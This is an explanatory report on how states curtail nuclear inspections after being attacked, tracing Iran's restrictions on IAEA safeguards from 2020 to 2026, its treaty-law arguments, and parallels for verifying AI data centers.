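# Curtailing inspections and transparency as a response to attack

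## What inspections show and how a state closes them

Under several international agreements, outside inspectors check what a state is doing with a technology that could also serve as a weapon. The inspectors cannot force their way in, so they depend on the state's cooperation, which it can withdraw if its programme is attacked. *Closing* means any such withdrawal, whether the state refuses a single visit, stops reporting what it owns, or leaves the agreement. For example, Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and eight days after the strikes ended, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors. Governments and scholars disagree about whether an attack excuses closing, whether closing protects the state by leaving the attacker unsure of what survived, and how much information it denies an attacker with good satellites. The same questions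 now arise for the data centers that train AI models, which a rival power might one day want to sabotage.

### What inspectors do

The vocabulary comes from the nuclear field. Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, which are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. Each state signs its own comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, based on the template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972).

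The process starts with a *declaration*, the state's own report of what it has. The first declaration covers all nuclear material subject to safeguards and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency draws up an inventory from it and sends inspectors to check it. The verified inventory is the *baseline* for measuring later changes. After that, the state reports each change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Inspectors compare the operator's books with those reports, count items, take samples and make their own measurements. The agency then states how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area, with the margin of error.

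The amount of missing material that matters depends on the material. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the fissile isotope) and 8 kg for plutonium. The agency also estimates that, if everything else were ready, a state would need one to three weeks to turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal weapon parts, and three to twelve months if it started with uranium below 20%. Because the first period is so short, inspectors aim to verify those highly enriched compounds every month.

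Iran's stockpile shows the difference between a declared and a verified figure. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the strikes began. No outside observer could have produced so precise a figure. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium, and the other 8 kg is based on information from Iran and estimates from past operating records. If all 440.9 kg were enriched to 60%, it would amount to a little over ten significant quantities.

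Inspectors also check whether a plant matches the design information the state has provided, including its layout, its capacity and the path that material takes through it. According to IAEA guidance, they return after maintenance to confirm that nobody has made a change that would permit unreported work. The agency also uses the design information to decide where to put seals and cameras. Between visits, these preserve *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that what inspectors verified has not changed. The IAEA had about 275 inspectors in regular field service in 2022 for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and in 2021 inspectors verified about 27,900 seals.

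Under the model agreement, the agency can also ask a state to clarify any report, a kind of follow-up that satellite images don't allow. If the answers are not sufficient, it can seek a special inspection with access beyond the usual points.

Some limits on inspections are deliberate. Routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, apart from specific information for its governing board, and a government can keep its most sensitive drawings on its own premises for inspectors to read there. The larger weakness is in detecting sites the state never declared. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but in practice inspectors could visit and monitor only what the government had declared, as Kerr and Nikitin (2017) told the US Congress in *States' Obligations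 Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Before 1991, Iraq ran an extensive covert weapons programme while the agency inspected its declared sites every year and noticed almost nothing.

The remedy was the *Additional Protocol*, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that chooses to adopt it must also report on its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture of sensitive equipment, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors may ask for access to places outside the declared sites at 24 hours' notice, and to any building on a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice. They may take swabs there, since traces of nuclear material can reveal undeclared work. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with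 the IAEA* counts 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, and 47 that had only the comprehensive agreement.

A smaller rule, *modified Code 3.1*, sets when a state must submit the design of a new nuclear plant. Until 1992 the design was due only 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. Under the modified rule, it is due as soon as the state decides to build. This can add years of warning, and it makes secrecy riskier because an undeclared plant is already a breach when it is half-built.

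A state can still watch a rival without the rival's help by using its own satellites and other sensors, known in arms control as *national technical means*. The agency has no spy satellites, but it buys commercial images. In February 2026 it told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried or whether the uranium was still inside, so it asked to go in and look. A government may have sharper satellites, as well as agents and intercepted calls, but it still cannot use them to weigh the material in the tunnel.

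### The steps of closing

A state can close by degrees. The mildest step in law is to end measures it accepted voluntarily. Iran never brought its Additional Protocol into force but applied it provisionally from January 2016. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and its other commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. At this step, inspectors mostly lose sight of what surrounds the declared programme, including workshops, mines, research without nuclear material, and unlisted places they could visit at short notice. The loss can be large. In June 2026 the IAEA could give no current figure for Iran's centrifuges because its inspectors had lost access to the centrifuge workshops in February 2021. A step that is milder in law does not always lose less information, and a state that wants to hide its capacity to rebuild may get most of what it wants from the mildest one.

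Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in the same month. Whether the rule is voluntary is disputed, and the agency holds that Iran is still legally bound to apply it. Since then, the agency has received no early designs for reactors that Iran has publicly announced.

A state may next refuse access to damaged sites, citing danger to the inspectors or the need to hide from an enemy what the bombs missed. The model agreement leaves some room for this. If a state concludes that unusual circumstances call for extended limits on access, it and the agency must promptly work out how the agency can still do its job, and the Director General reports the arrangement to the board. The state must also send a special report "without delay" if it believes that it may have lost material, or if the containment has changed so that somebody could remove some. Bombing may well cause both. A state can thus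 limit access to a ruined plant for a time, but it may not stay silent about what was inside. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a looser approach that Iran proposed in August 2025. Iran would report on the damaged plants up to a month after the two sides had finalised a new arrangement, and only then negotiate over cooperation there. A refusal at this stage hides how much material survived and in what condition, which is also what the attacker would most like to know.

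Suspending cooperation by law also cuts off information about sites that were not attacked. Under the Iranian law of 2 July 2025, cooperation stops until the country's Supreme National Security Council finds that certain conditions hold. The suspension covers accounting reports and design updates as well as inspections. The agency holds that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances, so in its view Iran's obligations are unchanged. In practice, Iran has allowed some inspections. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025 and again in June 2026, but in the period covered by the June 2026 account they had no access to the ten other declared facilities that were not struck in 2025.

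Expelling inspectors ends even exceptions like Bushehr. It also leaves nobody to read the cameras, check the seals or notice that a room has changed. The model agreement contains no procedure for expulsion, and a state that expels inspectors still has a duty to accept inspections. A state may, however, object to any individual inspector at any time, and the agency must then propose someone else. Iran used this right in August 2025 against two inspectors who had mistakenly carried some pages describing the inside of its Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna; the agency admitted the oversight but called the objection unjustified. A government could in effect expel the whole inspectorate by objecting to every name, so repeated refusals that impede inspection go to the board.

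A state can end the duty only by leaving the treaty. Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other members and to the UN Security Council, and must state what the events were. All its existing obligations continue during those three months. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as membership, so when the notice runs out the agency loses its right to reports and access, and its board no longer has a standard by which to find the state in breach. Older agreements on particular supplied items, which the comprehensive agreement had suspended, may come back into force, but they cover only the items they list.

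### Who ended the inspections, and when

The absence of inspectors from a bombed country does not show who made them leave. When the attacks began in June 2025, the IAEA stopped its field work for safety, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Iran's law came afterwards, so the gap in the record began with the attack and Iran's decision prolonged it. The IAEA calls the withdrawal necessary and the later suspension "deeply regrettable". Both have much the same effect on the accounting, since uranium that nobody has checked for a month is overdue whatever the reason. But inspectors who left for safety can return when the fighting stops, while expelled inspectors can return only if the host changes its mind. An estimate of the harm done by ending inspections should therefore exclude the weeks when bombing would have prevented them anyway.

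Some states curtail inspections after a strike, others under threat, sanctions or other pressure. A state under threat still has an intact programme to hide and may hope to prevent an attack. After a strike, a state is hiding what is left and may be trying to prevent another. Because of these differences, a case of one kind is weak evidence about the other. Iran has curtailed inspections in both situations. It gave up the Additional Protocol more than four years before the strikes of June 2025, and it suspended cooperation just after them. Governments have little reason to distinguish between the two, and in a letter of February 2026 Iran justified its refusal by citing both "acts of aggression and the continuation of threats".

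### What there is to close in AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a counterpart to the nuclear scheme for AI. It considers how states could check rules on *AI compute*, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centers that house them, and focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for months. As in the nuclear case, verifiers would have to confirm both that a state's declared uses are what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. The second task means accounting for the use of every known data center and finding any hidden ones. The proposed methods range from devices on or near the chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence, and many of the technical ones still need to be built or seriously tested.

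The United States and China probably have no binding duty to declare any of their data centers to each other. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described verified agreements as something that states "could eventually" have, and complained of a shortage of both rules and ways to check them. This is indirect evidence about October 2026, since it is more than a year old and not a survey of treaties. In September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI, which commits officials to talk but does not by itself give either side a list of the other's sites or a right to visit them.

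Company reporting differs from inspection even where a law requires it, because the company reports to its own government or to the public. A foreign rival learns only what becomes public and has no right to check it. Much of the reporting is also voluntary, and Baker and colleagues noted that some leading developers had published safety frameworks that lacked commitments. Outside evaluators working by agreement with a developer can learn more, since they handle the model itself. But the developer sets the terms and can end the agreement, and testing how a model behaves does not reveal how many chips a country has or where they are. American export controls on advanced chips are binding, and they applied to more than a dozen countries when Baker and colleagues wrote, but they restrict sales without requiring the buyer's government to open its data centers.

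Nuclear practice offers little precedent for binding the strongest powers to inspections. The United States and China are two of the five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons. The IAEA (2021) explains that these five accept safeguards only under voluntary offers, in which each state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open and the agency chooses among them. Neither country has had to declare its whole nuclear programme to inspectors as Iran has. If someone attacked either country's data centers, that country could reduce transparency only by ending practices that are already voluntary, and its rival would have no verified baseline for judging what had changed.

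## Iran from 2020 to 2026

Iran began restricting inspections of its nuclear programme more than four years before the air strikes of June 2025, during a series of sabotage attacks and killings. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. On 27 November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist whom Western governments regarded as the former head of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. Four days later, the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20%. The law also required it to stop applying the Additional Protocol if relief from sanctions on oil and banking did not come within two months.

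The killing seems to have hastened the law, but it was not the only cause. The bill was already before parliament, where many deputies wanted it, although President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed it. It was mainly a response to the sanctions that the United States had reimposed after leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. The law is therefore weak evidence that an assassination on its own leads a state to shut out inspectors.

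Iran carried out the threat on 23 February 2021, but as a compromise it let the IAEA's cameras keep recording at certain sites. Iran would hold the recordings and release them only if the United States lifted its sanctions. This gave inspectors a chance to fill the gap in their records later, and it gave Iran something to trade. When saboteurs struck Natanz again in April, Iran responded by increasing production and began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. This started the stockpile that has worried inspectors most since the 2025 strikes.

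The clearest case in these years of Iran restricting monitoring after an attack was at Karaj, west of Tehran, where a workshop made centrifuge parts. An attack on 23 June 2021 destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there and badly damaged another, and Iran then removed all four. In September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service their cameras around the country, but it kept them out of Karaj. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have hacked the cameras to plan the attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the idea absurd. Iran and the IAEA agreed in December to install new cameras. By then the workshop had gone unmonitored for months, and Iran had not produced the recording from the destroyed camera.

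Iran made its next large cut in June 2022, when it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras because the agency's 35-nation board had passed a resolution criticising it, not because of an attack. Over two years, Iran had reduced access in response to sanctions, sabotage and diplomatic censure.

### June and July 2025

The board's criticism concerned traces of uranium that inspectors had earlier found at several places Iran had never declared, and which Iran had not explained. Western officials suspect the traces could be further evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to an Associated Press report in Hindustan Times, *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*. Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful. In a later resolution, the IAEA board (2025) recalled five resolutions it had passed on Iran between June 2020 and November 2024.

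On 12 June 2025, the board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA, the board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council at that meeting, and would have needed another resolution to do so.

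That same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed, so inspectors planned to examine the design and visit the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the agency cancelled the visit.

The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Together, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the agency. The agency judges that the attacks affected seven that had held nuclear material and a research reactor under construction at Khondab that had none. Iran later said that attackers had also hit the new Isfahan plant. The other 13 facilities were unharmed.

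The finding of non-compliance came before the first bomb, so it could not have been a penalty for what Iran did afterwards. The strikes also cannot explain why Iran had left the traces unexplained for years. They did, however, prevent an inspection at Isfahan that Iran had accepted. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety, and the law suspending cooperation followed on 2 July.

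Grossi then proposed a way to restart inspections. Iran would send a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the damaged plants. Inspectors would continue to give advance notice of visits to the undamaged plants, and the two sides would discuss how to enter the damaged ones safely. At the end of July, the agency reminded Iran that the monthly check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

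### The Cairo agreement and the partial return

The talks led to an agreement that Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025. It set procedures for notifications and inspections at all of Iran's declared facilities, so Iran accepted, at least on paper, that the bombed ones remained open to inspection. Iran also agreed to report on the damaged facilities and the material in them. The agency says the procedures took account of the country's concerns while staying within Iran's existing safeguards agreement.

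Within three weeks, Iran was again under UN sanctions. In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom had started snapback, the procedure that restores the Security Council resolutions suspended under the 2015 deal. They had offered to delay it if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. By curtailing inspections, Iran therefore lost a chance to postpone the sanctions, although the formal ground for restoring them was its breach of the deal.

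Six resolutions, passed between 2006 and 2010, came back into effect on 28 September. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, all work on heavy water and all *reprocessing*, which means separating plutonium from used nuclear fuel. Iran must give the agency the access it needs to verify the suspension. The resolutions also call on Iran to follow the Additional Protocol. Iran regards the restored measures as null and void.

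President Masoud Pezeshkian called the sanctions "unfair, unjust, and illegal", and Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, noted that the details of the suspension were unclear. But inspectors did more in the following weeks than at any time since the war. The IAEA reported that during October and November they made three visits to the reactor units at Bushehr and seven visits to four facilities in Tehran. By its November report, the agency had visited 7 of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the facilities hit in the attacks.

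On 20 November, the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. According to L'Orient Today's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran*, 19 members voted for it, 3 against and 12 abstained. Iran told the agency the same day that it considered the Cairo agreement terminated, and Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation.

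Little of the agreement was left to terminate. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, which cites the agency's report of 12 November, Iran had already called the agreement void without formally notifying the agency and had taken no steps to carry it out. Iran had also never provided the promised account of the damaged plants.

The visits also continued after the agreement ended. By 29 January 2026, inspectors had visited four more of the undamaged facilities. In mid-February they went to a waste store at Karaj and to a small site in Tehran that Iran had declared separately from its 22 facilities. By 27 February, they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction, which held no nuclear material.

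The law of July 2025 had not ended inspections completely. Iran was deciding case by case, and it eventually let inspectors into nearly all the facilities that the attackers had spared but none that they had hit. Still, "at least once" in eight months is very little inspection. Before June 2025, inspectors had worked in Iranian facilities almost daily, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026).

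In a letter on 2 February 2026 about the damaged sites, Iran said that removing the threats against it would create the conditions for further cooperation. Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of perceived threats. He added that the agency had offered immediate talks on how Iran might report on the damaged sites and let inspectors in, and that Iran had not taken up the offer.

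### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran were negotiating indirectly in February 2026. Grossi attended their meetings in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification, and technical discussions were due in Vienna in the week of 2 March. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its work in the country for the second time in nine months.

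This war did less damage to nuclear sites than the first. Using satellite images, the agency identified damage to entrance buildings at one of the Natanz plants and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. It also found severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, which it does not count as a nuclear facility. According to the Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026), neither attacker had launched major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. That account differs from reports of new nuclear damage mainly in scale.

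The agency nevertheless lost nearly all the access it had recovered over the winter. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June, but Iran sent no information about its other declared facilities and did not let inspectors into any of them. These included laboratories in Tehran that Iran had opened to inspectors only months before.

In June 2026, the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The agency's record, which quotes the resolution, shows that the board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 over the undeclared sites. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

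The United States and Iran reached a memorandum in June, but it collapsed in July, and by early September the fighting was intensifying. In one week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. In late August, Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, had set a new condition for inspections. He said inspectors could not enter the damaged facilities until there was an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, so it is a reasonable source for the government's position but not for whether the sites are too dangerous to enter.

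On 9 September, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, as they had in November 2025, but four more members voted in favour and four fewer abstained. The resolution cited the finding of June 2025 and the demand of June 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. By curtailing inspections, Iran therefore strengthened a case against it that had begun with the unexplained uranium traces.

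The practical penalty has been small so far. When the IAEA board reported Iran in 2006, the UN Security Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Those measures had been back in effect for a year by September 2026, and Russia and China can veto new ones. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called the 2026 referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran was also under a naval blockade by then, and another UN resolution seems unlikely to add much pressure.

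Iran had threatened to retaliate if the resolution passed, but its first reaction did not mention retaliation. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible". Two weeks later, Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The two explanations are compatible, but engineers might make a damaged tunnel safe, whereas an agreement requires concessions from Washington. Araghchi had indirect contact with the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, in New York on 21 September, and said afterwards that Iran had presented a plan.

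The talks produced no settlement, and by mid-November President Trump was saying that the United States did not need an agreement with Iran to end the war. On 13 November, the agency sent its member states a confidential report urging Iran to take gradual steps towards the inspectors' return. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and said it could resume work at short notice. Iran ruled out a return to regular monitoring under current conditions.

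The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November. They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle now prevents access to the damaged sites, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Grossi's view contradicts what Najafi told the board in September. Outsiders cannot judge the state of each tunnel, and renewed bombing was a real danger while the war continued. But danger to inspectors does not explain why Iran has sent no written account of what its own staff know about the damaged plants and the uranium.

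On 29 November, Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes on them. He added that Iran had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Over ten months, Iranian officials had asked for an end to threats, a wartime protocol, a diplomatic agreement and a condemnation of the attacks, but they had not said which of these would be enough for Iran to reopen the sites to inspectors.

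### What the agency can no longer establish

In the three months before the November report, inspectors made only two visits, both to the Bushehr power station. The agency can no longer monitor the facilities that matter more for a weapon, some of which were bombed and some of which are undamaged. In the 1990s, Iran experimented with separating plutonium at one of the Tehran laboratories now closed to inspectors, and the agency cannot confirm whether any such work is under way there or at two related facilities.

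The largest gap in the agency's knowledge concerns Iran's enriched uranium. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of it on the day the 2025 strikes began, including 9,040.5 kg in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich as a gas. It does not know the current size, composition or whereabouts of any of this stockpile. Most attention has gone to the 440.9 kg of hexafluoride enriched up to 60%, but the agency also cannot locate the other 8,599.6 kg, which Iran had enriched to lower levels.

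The agency also cannot say whether Iran is still making centrifuges. It has had no current count of them since February 2021, but inspectors checked the declared uranium until the day of the attack. A full return to the conditions of early June 2025 would therefore restore inspections of declared uranium but not the centrifuge count.

Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the IAEA cannot find. Diplomats believe that it is in the tunnel complex there, but a senior diplomat said that its location remains unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material or has ever operated. In February 2026, it offered to examine the design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so that nobody would have to visit a bombed site.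 By November, Iran had still not shown it the plans. Iran says that the plant was attacked, but the agency cannot confirm this.

None of this establishes that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. The agency warned Iran in January 2026 that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place, and in its November report it stated that it could not reach that conclusion. It would have had to state the same thing if all the uranium lay untouched under rubble. Some signs suggest that much of the material has stayed where it was. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, and Reuters has reported an agency estimate of more than 200 kg at one site. These are estimates, and inspectors have not measured the uranium since the strikes. Iranian officials also say that the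 country has stopped enriching, which the agency can neither confirm nor refute.

The finding of non-compliance does not settle the question either, because it concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. A state can break its duty to report without diverting any declared uranium to a bomb programme.

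## Whether an attack releases a state from inspection

Iran made its fullest legal argument for refusing inspections on 9 September 2026, just before the IAEA board voted to report it to the Security Council. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), said that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but was unable to perform them. He did not claim that the bombing had freed Iran from its safeguards agreement.

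### Iran's case

Najafi argued that inspectors could not safely enter plants that the United States and Israel had attacked and might attack again. He said no country could give access "under continuing military operations and persistent threats". The agency had acted on the same reasoning in June 2025, when it stopped work and withdrew its staff. In Najafi's view, if danger justified the inspectors' departure, there were no grounds for blaming Iran for not letting them back in.

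Najafi then appealed to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make, interpret and end treaties. He cited Article 31 for the principle that a treaty, including a safeguards agreement, must be read together with the rest of international law. Articles 61 and 62, in his paraphrase, permit a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make the obligation impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances.

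Iran says that the attackers should answer for the gap in the agency's records because they created those circumstances. TRT Haber's *İran, nükleer denetimlerin durma nedenini ABD ve İsrail saldırılarına bağladı* reports that Najafi told the board in November that before the attacks the agency had known what had become of every gram of Iran's nuclear material. That is nearly true of the declared uranium, but the agency had lacked a centrifuge count since 2021, and its questions about undeclared material and sites remained unresolved.

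The IAEA's record supports Iran's position that the strikes were unlawful. According to the agency, Grossi reminded its board on the day the bombing began that resolutions by member states declare any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, or threat against one, a violation of international law and the UN Charter. But Iran's safeguards agreement is with the agency, which did not attack it. Iran therefore needs a rule that excuses it from its duty to the agency because of what others did.

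### The tests in treaty law

Under Article 61, a state may leave a treaty that has become impossible to carry out because an indispensable object has permanently disappeared. The drafters gave the example of an island that sinks beneath the sea. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may suspend the treaty but not leave it. A state cannot use the article if it caused the impossibility by breaking the treaty or another obligation to one of the parties.

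The strikes destroyed some things that inspectors used to check, such as centrifuge halls. But the safeguards agreement is mainly about nuclear material, and most of Iran's has probably survived in some form, along with the staff who looked after it. At most, Iran could claim that inspection is temporarily impossible at particular sites.

Article 62 applies to a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of what they still have to do under the treaty. It has the same exception for a state's own breach. In 1997, Hungary relied on both articles before the International Court of Justice to escape a treaty on dams on the Danube. The court rejected both arguments and said that a change of circumstances could release a state only in exceptional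 cases.

Iran could argue that it agreed to open its plants to inspection, under an agreement that took effect in May 1974, on the understanding that nobody would bomb them. It would be harder for Iran to show that the attacks transformed its obligations, because it owes the same reports and access as before the war, although both have become more dangerous to provide. Iran's best answer is that telling the agency where the uranium is kept has become a different kind of burden now that two states have shown they will bomb it.

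The exception for a state's own breach probably does not defeat Iran's claim. The board had found Iran in non-compliance the day before the first strikes, but the sites became dangerous because the attackers chose to bomb them, not because of Iran's earlier breach. Iran signed the Vienna Convention without ratifying it, but this matters little because the court treats these articles as largely customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the convention.

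A more basic problem is that Najafi denies Iran has suspended anything. Articles 61 and 62 are grounds for suspending or ending a treaty, and a state that has done neither has not used them. In November he said that Iran retained the right to suspend its obligations but had not yet exercised it, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* by Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. But Iran's law of July 2025 orders the suspension of cooperation.

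A state that is "simply unable" to perform would do better to plead *force majeure*, which excuses a failure while leaving the treaty in force. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility limit the plea to events beyond a state's control that make performance "materially impossible", not just harder or more expensive. Najafi applied the phrase "materially impossible" to access to the bombed plants. But something impracticable may still be possible, and that was the word Iran had used in February 2026, when it wrote, as the IAEA reported, that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) also used "impracticable" on the day of Najafi's speech.

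### The reply

The agency holds that Iran's agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. France, Germany, Britain and the United States repeated this in a joint September statement, which appears in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) took the same position. Neither text cites a legal source for such an absolute rule, and general treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty while it is impossible to carry out.

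A narrower argument, based on the safeguards agreement itself, is more persuasive. Article 68 of Iran's agreement requires a special report after a possible loss of nuclear material, and the agency reminded Iran of this duty on 7 November 2025. Bombing a uranium store is the kind of incident that triggers the duty, so it can hardly also cancel it. The agreement also includes a procedure for limiting access in unusual circumstances, which weakens any claim that the parties never expected serious disruption.

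Iran could also write a report without any inspector entering a tunnel. It may not know how much uranium lies under the rubble, but it could report what its staff do know and mark the rest as uncertain. In *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Japan's ambassador (Kaifu, 2025) acknowledged difficulties at the damaged plants but still asked Iran to submit the special report without delay.

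The agency also disputes Najafi's claim that it acted "unilaterally" in stopping inspections. Iran had agreed to the halt in field work. In a statement of 10 September 2025, Grossi called the halt "an inevitable suspension of the inspection work" (IAEA, 2025). He meant a pause in visits, which the agency had tried to end on 19 August 2025 by giving notice that it wanted to inspect three undamaged facilities.

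The four governments cited the agency's view that there was "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out of the damaged plants. This seems to cover hazards such as radiation and unstable buildings. It does not cover new air strikes, and one of the four governments was the most likely to carry them out. Iran complained of "persistent, explicit, and public threats" against its nuclear facilities by the American president, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). On 17 November, American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, a US military official said in JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran had good reason to postpone particular visits while this was going on.

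### The undamaged sites

Iran's argument is weakest for the 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not hit. In August 2025, Iran proposed that the agency ask for inspections there "on a case by case basis", and Najafi was still insisting on this in November 2026. If Iran would consider each request separately, it must think that it could grant some of them.

Iran did allow many inspections between the two wars. Inspectors were working there in November 2025, five months after the bombing had stopped. Yet Najafi complained that month that the board expected routine cooperation "even under bombardment", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

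Since the second war began, Iran has opened only Bushehr to inspectors. It told the agency on four dates in March and April 2026 that the Bushehr site had come under attack, but inspectors went there in June. They returned on 12–15 September, three days after Najafi had told the board that no country could give access in such conditions. If Iran could receive inspectors at a site it said had been attacked repeatedly, it could also have received them at a laboratory in Tehran.

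Fear of new strikes is a better reason to curtail inspections than impossibility, because it also applies to undamaged buildings. In the winter of 2025–26, inspectors were visiting Tehran only weeks before the attacks resumed. Iran may also think an enemy is less likely to hit a working power reactor than a laboratory, because striking the reactor could spread radiation.

But Iran has also withheld the paperwork on every declared facility except Bushehr. A wish for secrecy can explain that and the danger of air strikes cannot, which suggests that Iran decides what to allow partly by how much an inspection would reveal. Bushehr's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so an inspection there reveals little about what survived of Iran's own enrichment programme. The Tehran laboratories are more sensitive, and Iran could also have moved equipment or material into them since the last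 visit.

### How inspections could help an attacker

On the first day of the 2025 strikes, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. Each had a reasonable aim. A state under attack wants to move its uranium somewhere the enemy does not know about, while inspectors cannot rule out a secret bomb programme if uranium disappears from their records. Declaring the uranium's new location would defeat much of the purpose of moving it.

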